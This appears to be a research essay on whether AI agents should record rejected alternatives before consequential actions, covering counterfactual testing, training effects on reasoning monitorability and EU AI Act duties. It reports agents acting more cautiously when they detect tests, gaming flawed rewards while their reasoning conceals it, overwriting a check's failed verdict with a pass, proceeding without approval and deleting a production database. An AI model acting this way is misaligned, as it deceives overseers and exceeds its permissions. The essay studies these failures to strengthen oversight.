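An agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of this even in their simple classification tasks. A replay gives an agent more clues, such as old dates or a tool that returns suspiciously neat answers. *DNative-Twin* labels its simulated tool calls as belonging to the copy, and an agent that can see that label can tell it is in a test. If an agent that was careless in real use became cautious in the test, its old record would look better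 than it was.

### Testing every record or a sample

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete CHIVE investigation costs about one to two dollars. This covers the AI investigator and judge but not the model under study, which the researchers ran on their own computers. They found that a cheaper investigator could do the work for less than a tenth of the price.

Tests of an agent's record would be easier to design than CHIVE's but more expensive to run. The record already names the options and the reversal condition, so the tester needs less help thinking of experiments. But CHIVE's responses were at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before deciding. The storage-volume test needs 120 runs. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a run, testing one record would cost $60. A company whose agents write 10,000 records a month would pay $600,000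 to test them all, or $12,000 to test 200.

Lumbroso favours the second approach, in which the agent writes a record each time and the company periodically tests a sample. A random sample of 200 is enough to estimate roughly how reliable the records are. If 20 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 7% and 15%. The company can compare this rate across models, or between deletions and payments, and decide how far to rely on the records.

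A sample is much worse at finding rare failures. If one record in a thousand is dangerously misleading, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues say that their own measure, which is an average, may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

A mixed approach seems more sensible. The company could test a random sample of records to estimate the failure rate, and also test the records for its most damaging kinds of action. It should report the two sets of results separately so that the second doesn't distort the estimate. For a few actions, it could test the record before allowing the action, since someone has to review the action anyway. A handful of runs that change only the fact in the reversal condition would cost a few dollars at the price above. They could show that changing this fact doesn't change the agent's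 choice, but they would be unlikely to uncover an unstated reason.

Testing only a sample of records saves money on runs but not on storage. A company can't know in advance which of 10,000 deletions will cause a disaster, so it has to keep the brief, the settings and the tool results for all of them if it wants to be able to test that deletion's record afterwards.

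## Would agents' records become boilerplate, and does writing them change what agents do?

The most direct evidence on boilerplate is Lumbroso's audit of only ten reversal conditions from everyday work under his ORRCF convention. Every one stated the consequences of being wrong instead of a fact that would change the choice.

Lumbroso blames drift, not intention, and the drift is understandable because "what if this is wrong?" invites an answer about damage. Estimates of that damage are often doubtful too. They may assume human working hours when an agent would do the repair, or treat time as scarce when nobody has said so. Even a correct estimate gives a tester nothing to change. Lumbroso suggests keeping the estimate but stating what depends on it. In the hypothetical record for volume 17, "restoring the volume would take about a day" could become "if copying took two minutes instead of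 40, I would copy", which a tester can try.

Ten conditions from one person's projects are a tiny sample. Even if the sample were representative, the true share of such conditions could be as low as about 70%. Lumbroso also doesn't separate the conditions that models wrote from those that people wrote.

These conditions aren't boilerplate in the usual sense, either. The week of migration work in Lumbroso's login example is specific to one project, so a search for copied text wouldn't flag it.

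### Larger samples of similar text

Coding agents have produced far larger collections of text, but little of it lists rejected options. In the closest match, *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) logged nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code. Their agent interviews the user, then writes a decision record with the discarded alternatives, the consequences and an observable trigger for reviewing the decision. A second model checks the record against a fixed list of defects.

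Reports from that model survive for four records, three of which had a blocking defect at first review. Seven of the eight blocking findings were that a record covered two decisions, and none of the eight concerned the alternatives or the trigger. Those fields may have been sound, or the checklist may not have tested whether an option was real.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with descriptions. In 406 of them (1.7%), the description seriously mismatched the code, most often by claiming a change that the code didn't contain. Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. So agents mostly describe their changes correctly, and reviewers may notice when they don't, although worse code in the mismatched requests may also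 explain the lower acceptance rate.

A note can describe a change accurately without explaining why it was made. Stetsenko claims, without measuring it, that the notes agents attach to code changes typically summarise the change without giving reasons for it. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) measured a similar problem in the notes developers left on 277 edits to agent skills, which are reusable instructions for AI agents. The most common type of reason named a goal, such as supporting another platform. For every kind of edit, this type of reason appeared at between 0.80 and 1.31 times its overall rate, where 1 would mean that the reason gives no information about the kind of edit.

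### Why specific wording can be empty

For agents, that ratio is probably a better sign of boilerplate than copied text. Officials who write impact statements save effort by copying, so reused text shows where they may have taken a shortcut. A model can easily generate new wording for every case. It can also fill in the volume number, the platform team's hours and the name of the script, and still give a reason that would have suited any choice.

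An operator could check for boilerplate by sorting the reasons in a month of records into types and counting them. Suppose "asking the user would cause delay" appears, in various wordings, in 60% of the records about deletions and the same share of those about payments and emails. Even if the reason is true every time, a reviewer learns nothing from it about the particular case. Layout is also a poor guide, because a tidy record may only reflect which product wrote it. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists, while Cursor tended to write polite plain text.

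A reason can be specific, correct and useful without having influenced the choice. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models write reasons for 100 design decisions made by human developers. The models recovered 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments. Roughly two-thirds of what the models wrote was helpful but missing from the experts' answers, and only 2% to 3% was potentially misleading. Even these old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could write useful reasons for decisions they had no part in.

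Agents can also reject options for reasons specific to the case. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to work out which people in a database were eligible for direct marketing. In thirty runs whose instructions specified the purpose, it wrote 108 passages rejecting loose readings of the data, such as counting people whose consent field was blank. In one run, it excluded three people marked as having consented because their consent was undated. The study treats these passages as behaviour, not as evidence of how the agent reasoned. It also found that the agent's good judgement was decisive only when somebody had specified the purpose, so a clear statement of the goal may improve a record more than extra fields do.

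### Does comparing options improve the choice?

Even a record that nobody reads would be worth having if writing it led the agent to a better action. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, models develop several lines of reasoning or justify each step before taking it.

In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about each question in four ways, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. Their system selected two of the four lines of reasoning, checked them for faults such as circular arguments, and made repairs in up to ten rounds before committing to an answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

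| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning with no detected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.8% | 7.4% |
| One line of reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% |
| Debate among several agents | 43.1% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 43.7% | 81.4% |
| Full system without repairs | 44.0% | 33.7% |

The full system beat a single line of reasoning by about five percentage points, but choosing the better of two answers did nearly as well, at 42.9%. Auditing and repair made the reasoning much cleaner without producing more correct answers. The improvement in the last column is also somewhat circular, because the same auditing procedure guided the repairs and counted the remaining faults. The system needs at least four lines of reasoning instead of one, plus the audits, and Yuan and colleagues accept that this may be wasteful on simple tasks.

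These were small models answering quiz questions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to agents. But the gain seems to have come from making several real attempts. An agent that decides to delete a volume and then writes one sentence about each alternative has made only one attempt. A harness could instead ask for two or three plans, each written without seeing the others, and then have the agent compare them.

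Requiring agents to justify each step seems to do little unless something acts on the justifications. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up more private data than a request requires, such as a banking agent that also fetches the transaction history when a user asks for a balance. Across 720 requests and seven models, agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. The paper's method, SelfAudit, makes the agent justify each planned call from the user's words, then removes the calls the agent can't justify. This cut unnecessary access to private data by 43%, mostly by removing calls rather than by having the agent write justifications.

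Zhang and colleagues suggest why agents reach for too many tools. In their model, an agent calls a tool when it thinks the probability that the task needs it is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of an unnecessary call / (cost of an unnecessary call + cost of missing a needed one)

If an agent treats a missed call as four times as bad as an unnecessary one, it will call a tool whenever it thinks the chance of needing it is above 1/5, so it will make a call that it thinks is 75% likely to be unnecessary. This is a proposed interpretation of the results, not a measured mechanism. If it is roughly right, writing a reason wouldn't necessarily help, because it doesn't change how bad the agent considers either mistake. The same bias could make an agent too ready to reject the no-action option.

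An agent can also set out the options correctly and still go wrong. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the agent asked them whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and took their unclear reply as consent to replace them. The reviewing model rightly objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but nothing stopped the agent from going ahead. It edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking again. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to undo the change.

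### Better driving without better reasons

Even if agents that write records make fewer mistakes, this won't show that the recorded reasons are true. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write brief reasoning before they plan a path. They distinguished functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning.

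The researchers first compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes those with higher scores, or rewards, more likely. In 200 scenes, the planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained their own planner with different rewards and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

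| Training | Path error (lower is better) | Fully consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for an accurate path and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Reasoning counted as consistent if another model found no contradiction among the scene, its description, the reason given, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. Rewarding consistency raised the path error by about 4%, which seems a modest loss of accuracy. Without that reward, the planner could write that slowing down for a cyclist was necessary, but then speed up.

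Consistency should matter most in rare emergencies, but the evidence there is thin. In 66 scenes with artificial hazards, the planner with the consistency reward responded properly in both its reasoning and its path five times, compared with three times for the planner trained only for accuracy. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model can write a fully consistent account and still choose its action through a different process.

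### How training changes what models reveal

A company might want to train its agents to write better records, and the simplest score is whether the reviewer approved the action. Suppose an agent writes two records for the same harmful deletion. In one, it admits that it hasn't looked for a backup, and the reviewer refuses. In the other, it leaves this out, and the reviewer approves. If approval earns a reward, training makes the second kind of record more common, though nobody intended it. Lumbroso similarly argues that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor, not the task. People also tend to argue towards the views of those who will judge them when they know those views, but training would build the habit into the model.

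A flawed reward can make reasoning uninformative even if nobody scores the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it, and another asked for correct code but rewarded code that failed some tests. By the end of training, the models exploited the flawed reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitoring model that read the instructions and the reasoning caught only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. A stronger monitor helped only slightly.

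Their remedy was to have another model infer from past attempts what the reward actually favoured, and then to retrain the models to state this in their reasoning. The monitor then caught 85% of the cases, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. The retrained models still exploited the reward 79% of the time, which was little improvement.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded informative reasoning without asking a monitor for its opinion. Their method has the model respond to the same prompt several times. For each output, it compares how probable the output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts:

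score = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all the reasoning)

(The researchers also divide this by the length of the output.) Suppose an agent deletes a volume in two runs out of four and copies it in the other two. If deletion has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from the deletion runs and 0.1 after the reasoning from the copying runs, the average is 0.5 and the score for a deletion is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning is boilerplate that suits either choice equally well, the two probabilities are the same and the score is log(1), or 0. The score is therefore close to a direct measure of boilerplate. But an agent that deletes the volume in every run also scores about 0, even if its reasons are honest.

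In one experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasoning. A monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before the new training and 93.1% afterwards. Denials also fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the conversations about defective products. In another experiment, a model wrote code that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A monitor caught 1.4% of these failures before the training and 37.4% afterwards, with few extra false alarms. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe.

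The training did less to make the reasoning affect the answer. On hard science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by ten percentage points rose only from 42% to at most 46%, and that increase could be due to chance. Anwar and colleagues deliberately created the worst failures they repaired, so they can't say whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

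Companies might also train agents to write less, since reviewers are busy. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason more briefly in 15 settings. In 11 of them, the reasoning became significantly less useful for predicting the model's answers in related cases, as measured by normalized simulatability gain (NSG). Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, not from information missing from the reasoning. For instance, Olmo3-7B at first diagnosed diabetes almost entirely by glucose level, and its reasoning showed this. After training, its reasoning still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, and its NSG on these cases fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A reader who saw only the reasoning would hardly have noticed the change.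 In another setting, the reasoning became 65% shorter and NSG rose slightly, so brevity isn't harmful in itself.

### Rewarding prediction instead of approval

A reward could instead depend on whether a record helps a reader predict what the agent does when a fact changes. An agent that wrote "if another service uses the volume, I will copy it" would earn a reward if it did so, while one that wrote only "B would cause delay" would earn little.

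Hase and Potts train models in a similar way, on reasoning that lets a monitor predict the models' answers to altered questions. Yan and Hewitt object that this assumes the developers already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The CHIVE experiments give another reason for caution, since training on past explanations produced confident new ones that misled the stronger predictors.

The score has to come from rerunning the agent. If it came only from a reader's judgement that the record supports a clear prediction, the agent could learn to write clear conditions unrelated to its behaviour. Even with reruns, an agent can earn the reward by changing its behaviour to match its records. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, and they use revelation for cases where the behaviour stays the same and the reasoning exposes it. Replacement was welcome when the customer-support model stopped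 denying defects, but it would be less welcome if an agent adopted a crude rule, such as always deleting staging volumes, because the rule was easy to state. A company would therefore have to score the quality of the action separately.

### Protecting the records

These results favour keeping the reviewer's approval out of the training reward, but approval can still affect training indirectly. If the harness blocks refused actions and the agent earns a reward for finishing the task, the agent is still rewarded for writing persuasive records. The same happens if a company trains its next model only on sessions that ended successfully, because refusals have removed many of the candid records. During training, the company could let refused actions run in a simulated copy of the system and score the results there, so that an agent loses no reward by admitting what it hasn't checked.

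This precaution would not be enough, because the models that Yan and Hewitt trained stopped revealing what they were doing even though no reviewer was involved. A company should repeat its counterfactual tests after each round of training, using changes that were not used in training. Otherwise it may be relying on old results for a model whose behaviour no longer matches the reasons it gives.

The agent should not run or grade the checks on its own records. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the model that managed the work also recorded whether each check had passed. It once logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script failed only because it edited the wrong row. The model also added its own text to 39 of the 81 recorded requests to the reviewing model, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems. A harness can avoid this by sending the record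 directly to the reviewer and storing the results in a protected log like Sato's.

When an agent's reason depends on a fact that software can look up, the harness should look it up. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an agent's stated rationale counts as evidence only when it is tied to a check of this kind. For volume 17, the harness would check the list of services before allowing the deletion, so the written reason would have a consequence, as it does in SelfAudit.

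A similar check could catch the fault in Lumbroso's ten conditions. When the agent submits a record, a second model could try to name an observation that would trigger the reversal condition, and return the record if it can't. All ten would presumably have failed. But the company should not reward the agent for passing, or the agent may learn to write sentences that only look like conditions.

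## Does any law already require such records, and should one?

The European Union's AI Act is probably the most far-reaching law on AI, but it doesn't require an AI agent to record the options it rejected. For "high-risk" systems, it does require logs, human oversight and, for some decisions, an explanation. These systems are either AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I), or AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit (Annex III).

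### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article does not mention reasons or alternatives.

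Sato nevertheless presents the Intent Declaration Primitive as the technical specification that satisfies Article 12, while noting that the draft is not legal advice. According to Sato, the article requires enough information for people to review a system's decisions afterwards and sets minimum contents for high-risk systems in general. The official text doesn't contain that review requirement, and it sets minimum contents only for biometric identification. A log of declared reasons may be one way to comply, but an ordinary action log may be enough.

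The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to interpret a system's output, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on the output. A record of rejected alternatives could help them interpret an action, but the article generally doesn't require anyone to approve an action in advance. A stop button would have done little to help PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database.

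Remote biometric identification is an exception. A company may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although other laws can lift this rule for policing and border control. The log must name those people, but it doesn't have to give their reasons.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation after a company or public body has used an Annex III system, with some exceptions, to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn what part a ranking program played, but not necessarily what else the employer considered. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc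 argues that this right may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

The Act's closest equivalent to an alternatives record covers a choice made by a company rather than an agent. Companies may sometimes use sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in an AI system. Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted, requires them to record why they needed that data and why other data would not work. Because the Act explicitly requires a record of a rejected alternative there, it is harder to argue that Article 12 implicitly requires the same of every agent.

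### When the duties start, and which agents they cover

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, also postponed the logging and oversight duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and oversight for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and oversight for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation on request for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |

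The last date is somewhat uncertain. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian guide from before the amendment, gives the same starting date. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

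Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It may be hard to say when an agent's design has changed significantly, because companies often replace the underlying model, and an agent with a memory can change its behaviour without any update. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

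The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for AI systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The standards for logging and oversight were still in development, so their drafters could still decide how much explanation a log must include.

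The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, and an accounting agent is high-risk if it judges creditworthiness. For coding agents, which run tests and deploy software, they list transparency and cybersecurity rules but no high-risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also classify systems by intended purpose. If that purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III, the system can't be high-risk under that list.

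The PocketOS agent would probably not have been high-risk by this test. The Act classifies systems by purpose, whereas a rule about consequential actions would apply to individual actions. From December 2027, a recruitment agent will have to meet the logging requirement even if it mostly schedules interviews, while a coding agent that can delete a production database may not have to. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

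### Assessing a system or recording an action

Other rules require an organisation to account for a whole system. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, the federal regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risks, and document and monitor each model throughout its life. A bank can meet these expectations without making an agent explain each payment.

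Before a Canadian federal department puts an automated decision system into use, officials complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. An assessment of a benefits system could lead a department to keep human caseworkers for difficult claims, but it couldn't show why the system refused a particular applicant.

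Environmental review is more like these assessments than like a record of one agent's action, because an agency has months to study a single large project. Before a company installs a coding agent, it could likewise ask whether the agent should be able to reach production data. That is the best time to ask, since the company can still change the agent's access keys. A record of rejected alternatives is for choices that nobody foresaw before installation.

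Andrew Selbst, a law professor, discusses the environmental model in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He identifies two goals for such assessments: to make companies consider harm early enough to prevent it, and to create documents that help policymakers learn. The first depends on good faith, because only the company knows enough about its system to assess it. This gives the company a lot of discretion, and its wish to make money and avoid liability will influence its choices. Selbst expects companies to undermine the first goal, at least in the short term, but thinks the second can succeed without full compliance. An agent's record also depends on the company's good faith, since the company chooses the agent, the harness and usually the reviewer.

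### What a mandate could achieve

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who can't see why an algorithm refused them credit or a job can't challenge a wrong decision, and that companies then escape scrutiny. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both texts defend the right to an explanation in Article 86, not a duty to record alternatives. But a company would find it harder to tailor a record to a lawsuit if the agent had to write it before acting.

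This evidence is useful only if it is true. In the CHIVE experiments, models' explanations of their own unexpected behaviour didn't help predictors at all, and a court might give a fluent record more weight than it deserves. A record of rejected options is also more useful to some victims than to others. A job applicant could dispute a record that the agent decided not to interview her because of a gap in her CV. The drivers at the rental counters needed their bookings back, whether or not the agent had considered asking for a password.

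A mandate could also produce records that regulators can compare. Sato wants companies to analyse their logs of declared reasons, first internally and eventually across industries. A compulsory record for each deletion would give the total number of deletions, which today's collections of agent incidents lack, but a plain action log would do so with less effort. Only records of rejected alternatives could show how often agents decided against asking first and what reasons they gave, and regulators would have to allow for some of those reasons being made up.

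Finally, developers might build more careful agents if they knew that outsiders would read the records. Selbst's argument is one reason to doubt this. Another is what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem, in which several companies share responsibility for an agent and a duty on one may not cover the others. At PocketOS, the model, the harness and the storage came from three companies. The harness maker was best placed to require a record before the deletion, but the model maker had the most influence over whether the record would be honest, so a mandate would need to give duties to both.

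### What it could cost

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time. New paperwork would add to that burden, though writing it takes little time. The better record for volume 17 is about 200 words long, which a model can generate in seconds.

Reading the records takes much longer. If a company's agents wrote 10,000 records a month and a person spent two minutes on each, the reading would take 333 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. An agent that stops for approval at 2 a.m. might also wait until morning. Requiring records for only a short list of actions would reduce both the reading time and the delays. An AI reviewer would reduce them further, but it can miss problems or choose the wrong remedy.

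Records can expose private information about people who aren't involved in the dispute. An agent that explains why it preferred one job applicant might mention another's illness. Sato's format lets an operator restrict where a record goes, and an analysis of records across a company must cover a minimum number of sessions so that no single session stands out. But an investigator looking into one decision needs the full text. A company could protect privacy by limiting access and deleting records after a fixed period, but deletion would make counterfactual tests impossible.

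Another objection is that the records could falsely reassure people. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a speaker named Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and think they no longer have to worry about the AI. Managers might react the same way to a complete set of tidy records. Regular counterfactual tests would also give them a failure rate, but a law that required only the records would not produce one.

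Approval also gives a company someone to blame. Suppose an employee approves the deletion of volume 17 because the agent's record lists the staging tests as its only user, but production uses it too. The company could blame her, even if it gave her 200 approvals to handle that day. Article 14 carries a similar risk, because overseers are expected to stay aware of automation bias even when their workload or the system's design encourages it. But a record can protect the employee, because it preserves what the agent told her. A mandate could go further and state that her approval doesn't release the company from liability.

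### Protections that don't depend on the agent's account

A company can prevent a lot of harm without asking the agent for reasons. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirements call for limits on an agent's access that are enforced outside the model, where its output can't override them. They also want companies to list every external action an agent can take and the systems and people each action affects. That list could be a starting point for deciding which actions need a record.

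| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions that the task doesn't need | Bad choices within the task |
| Delayed execution | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes nobody notices, and harm from waiting |
| Backups and undo | Lost or altered data | Leaked data, messages people have read, and disruption during recovery |
| Alternatives record | Poor judgement that a reviewer can spot and stop | Facts and options that the agent left out |

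Narrow permissions or a delay could have prevented the loss at PocketOS, and backups eventually reversed it. There is also more direct evidence for such measures than for records. Kaya and colleagues saw no permanent loss of protected rows on the database that takes automatic snapshots. No experiment has measured how many losses a requirement to list rejected options would prevent.

A record adds most when the agent has permission to act, nobody can undo the action and the right choice depends on circumstances. For example, an agent that pays suppliers might receive an invoice with new bank details. It could pay the new account, pay the old one, or ask someone to phone the supplier. Limiting its permissions doesn't help, because paying invoices is its job. A delay helps only if someone checks the payment, and a bank may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster. If the agent writes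 that it rejected the phone call because the invoice is due today, a reviewer can see that it should have risked a late fee rather than fraud.

Even here, a fixed rule would work better if the company had thought to write one. The harness could hold every payment to a new account until somebody confirmed the details by phone, whatever the agent wrote. The record is more useful when no rule covers the action, such as sending an email to an angry customer that might admit legal fault. After reading a few records about such emails, the company might write a rule for them too.

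### Who would read the records, and what if one is false?

The reviewer needs the record before the agent acts and can use only a short one. A regulator or court reads it much later and may want everything the agent saw. The drivers in the PocketOS case would probably never have asked for the record.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Claude Code, which Anthropic builds on its own models, would presumably come under the AI Office, while Cursor running an Anthropic model would come under national authorities. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to explain their systems and keep the documents it considers necessary. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents that companies keep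 under the AI Act, but this power may not cover records they keep voluntarily.

A company that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine. This would clearly cover a record the company had edited. It is less clear whether it would cover an exact copy of what the agent wrote, if the company didn't know that the reasons in it were false. The company would be in a weaker position if it had presented the agent's text as its own explanation of what happened.

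A missing record could matter more in a private lawsuit. The revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues include among the laws that apply to agents, treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the product was defective if the maker doesn't, though the maker can try to rebut this. PocketOS could not have used these rules to claim for its database, because they compensate individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes.

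Heavy penalties for false reasons could make records worse by giving companies a reason to prefer vague ones, which are harder to prove false. In the record for volume 17, the agent's admission that it had not checked for a backup is one of the most useful parts for a reviewer, but a claimant's lawyer would also quote it. A law could instead penalise missing or altered records, which are easier to detect than false reasons, and require a company to investigate when its agents' records fail counterfactual tests. The company would then have more reason to keep the admission than to delete it.
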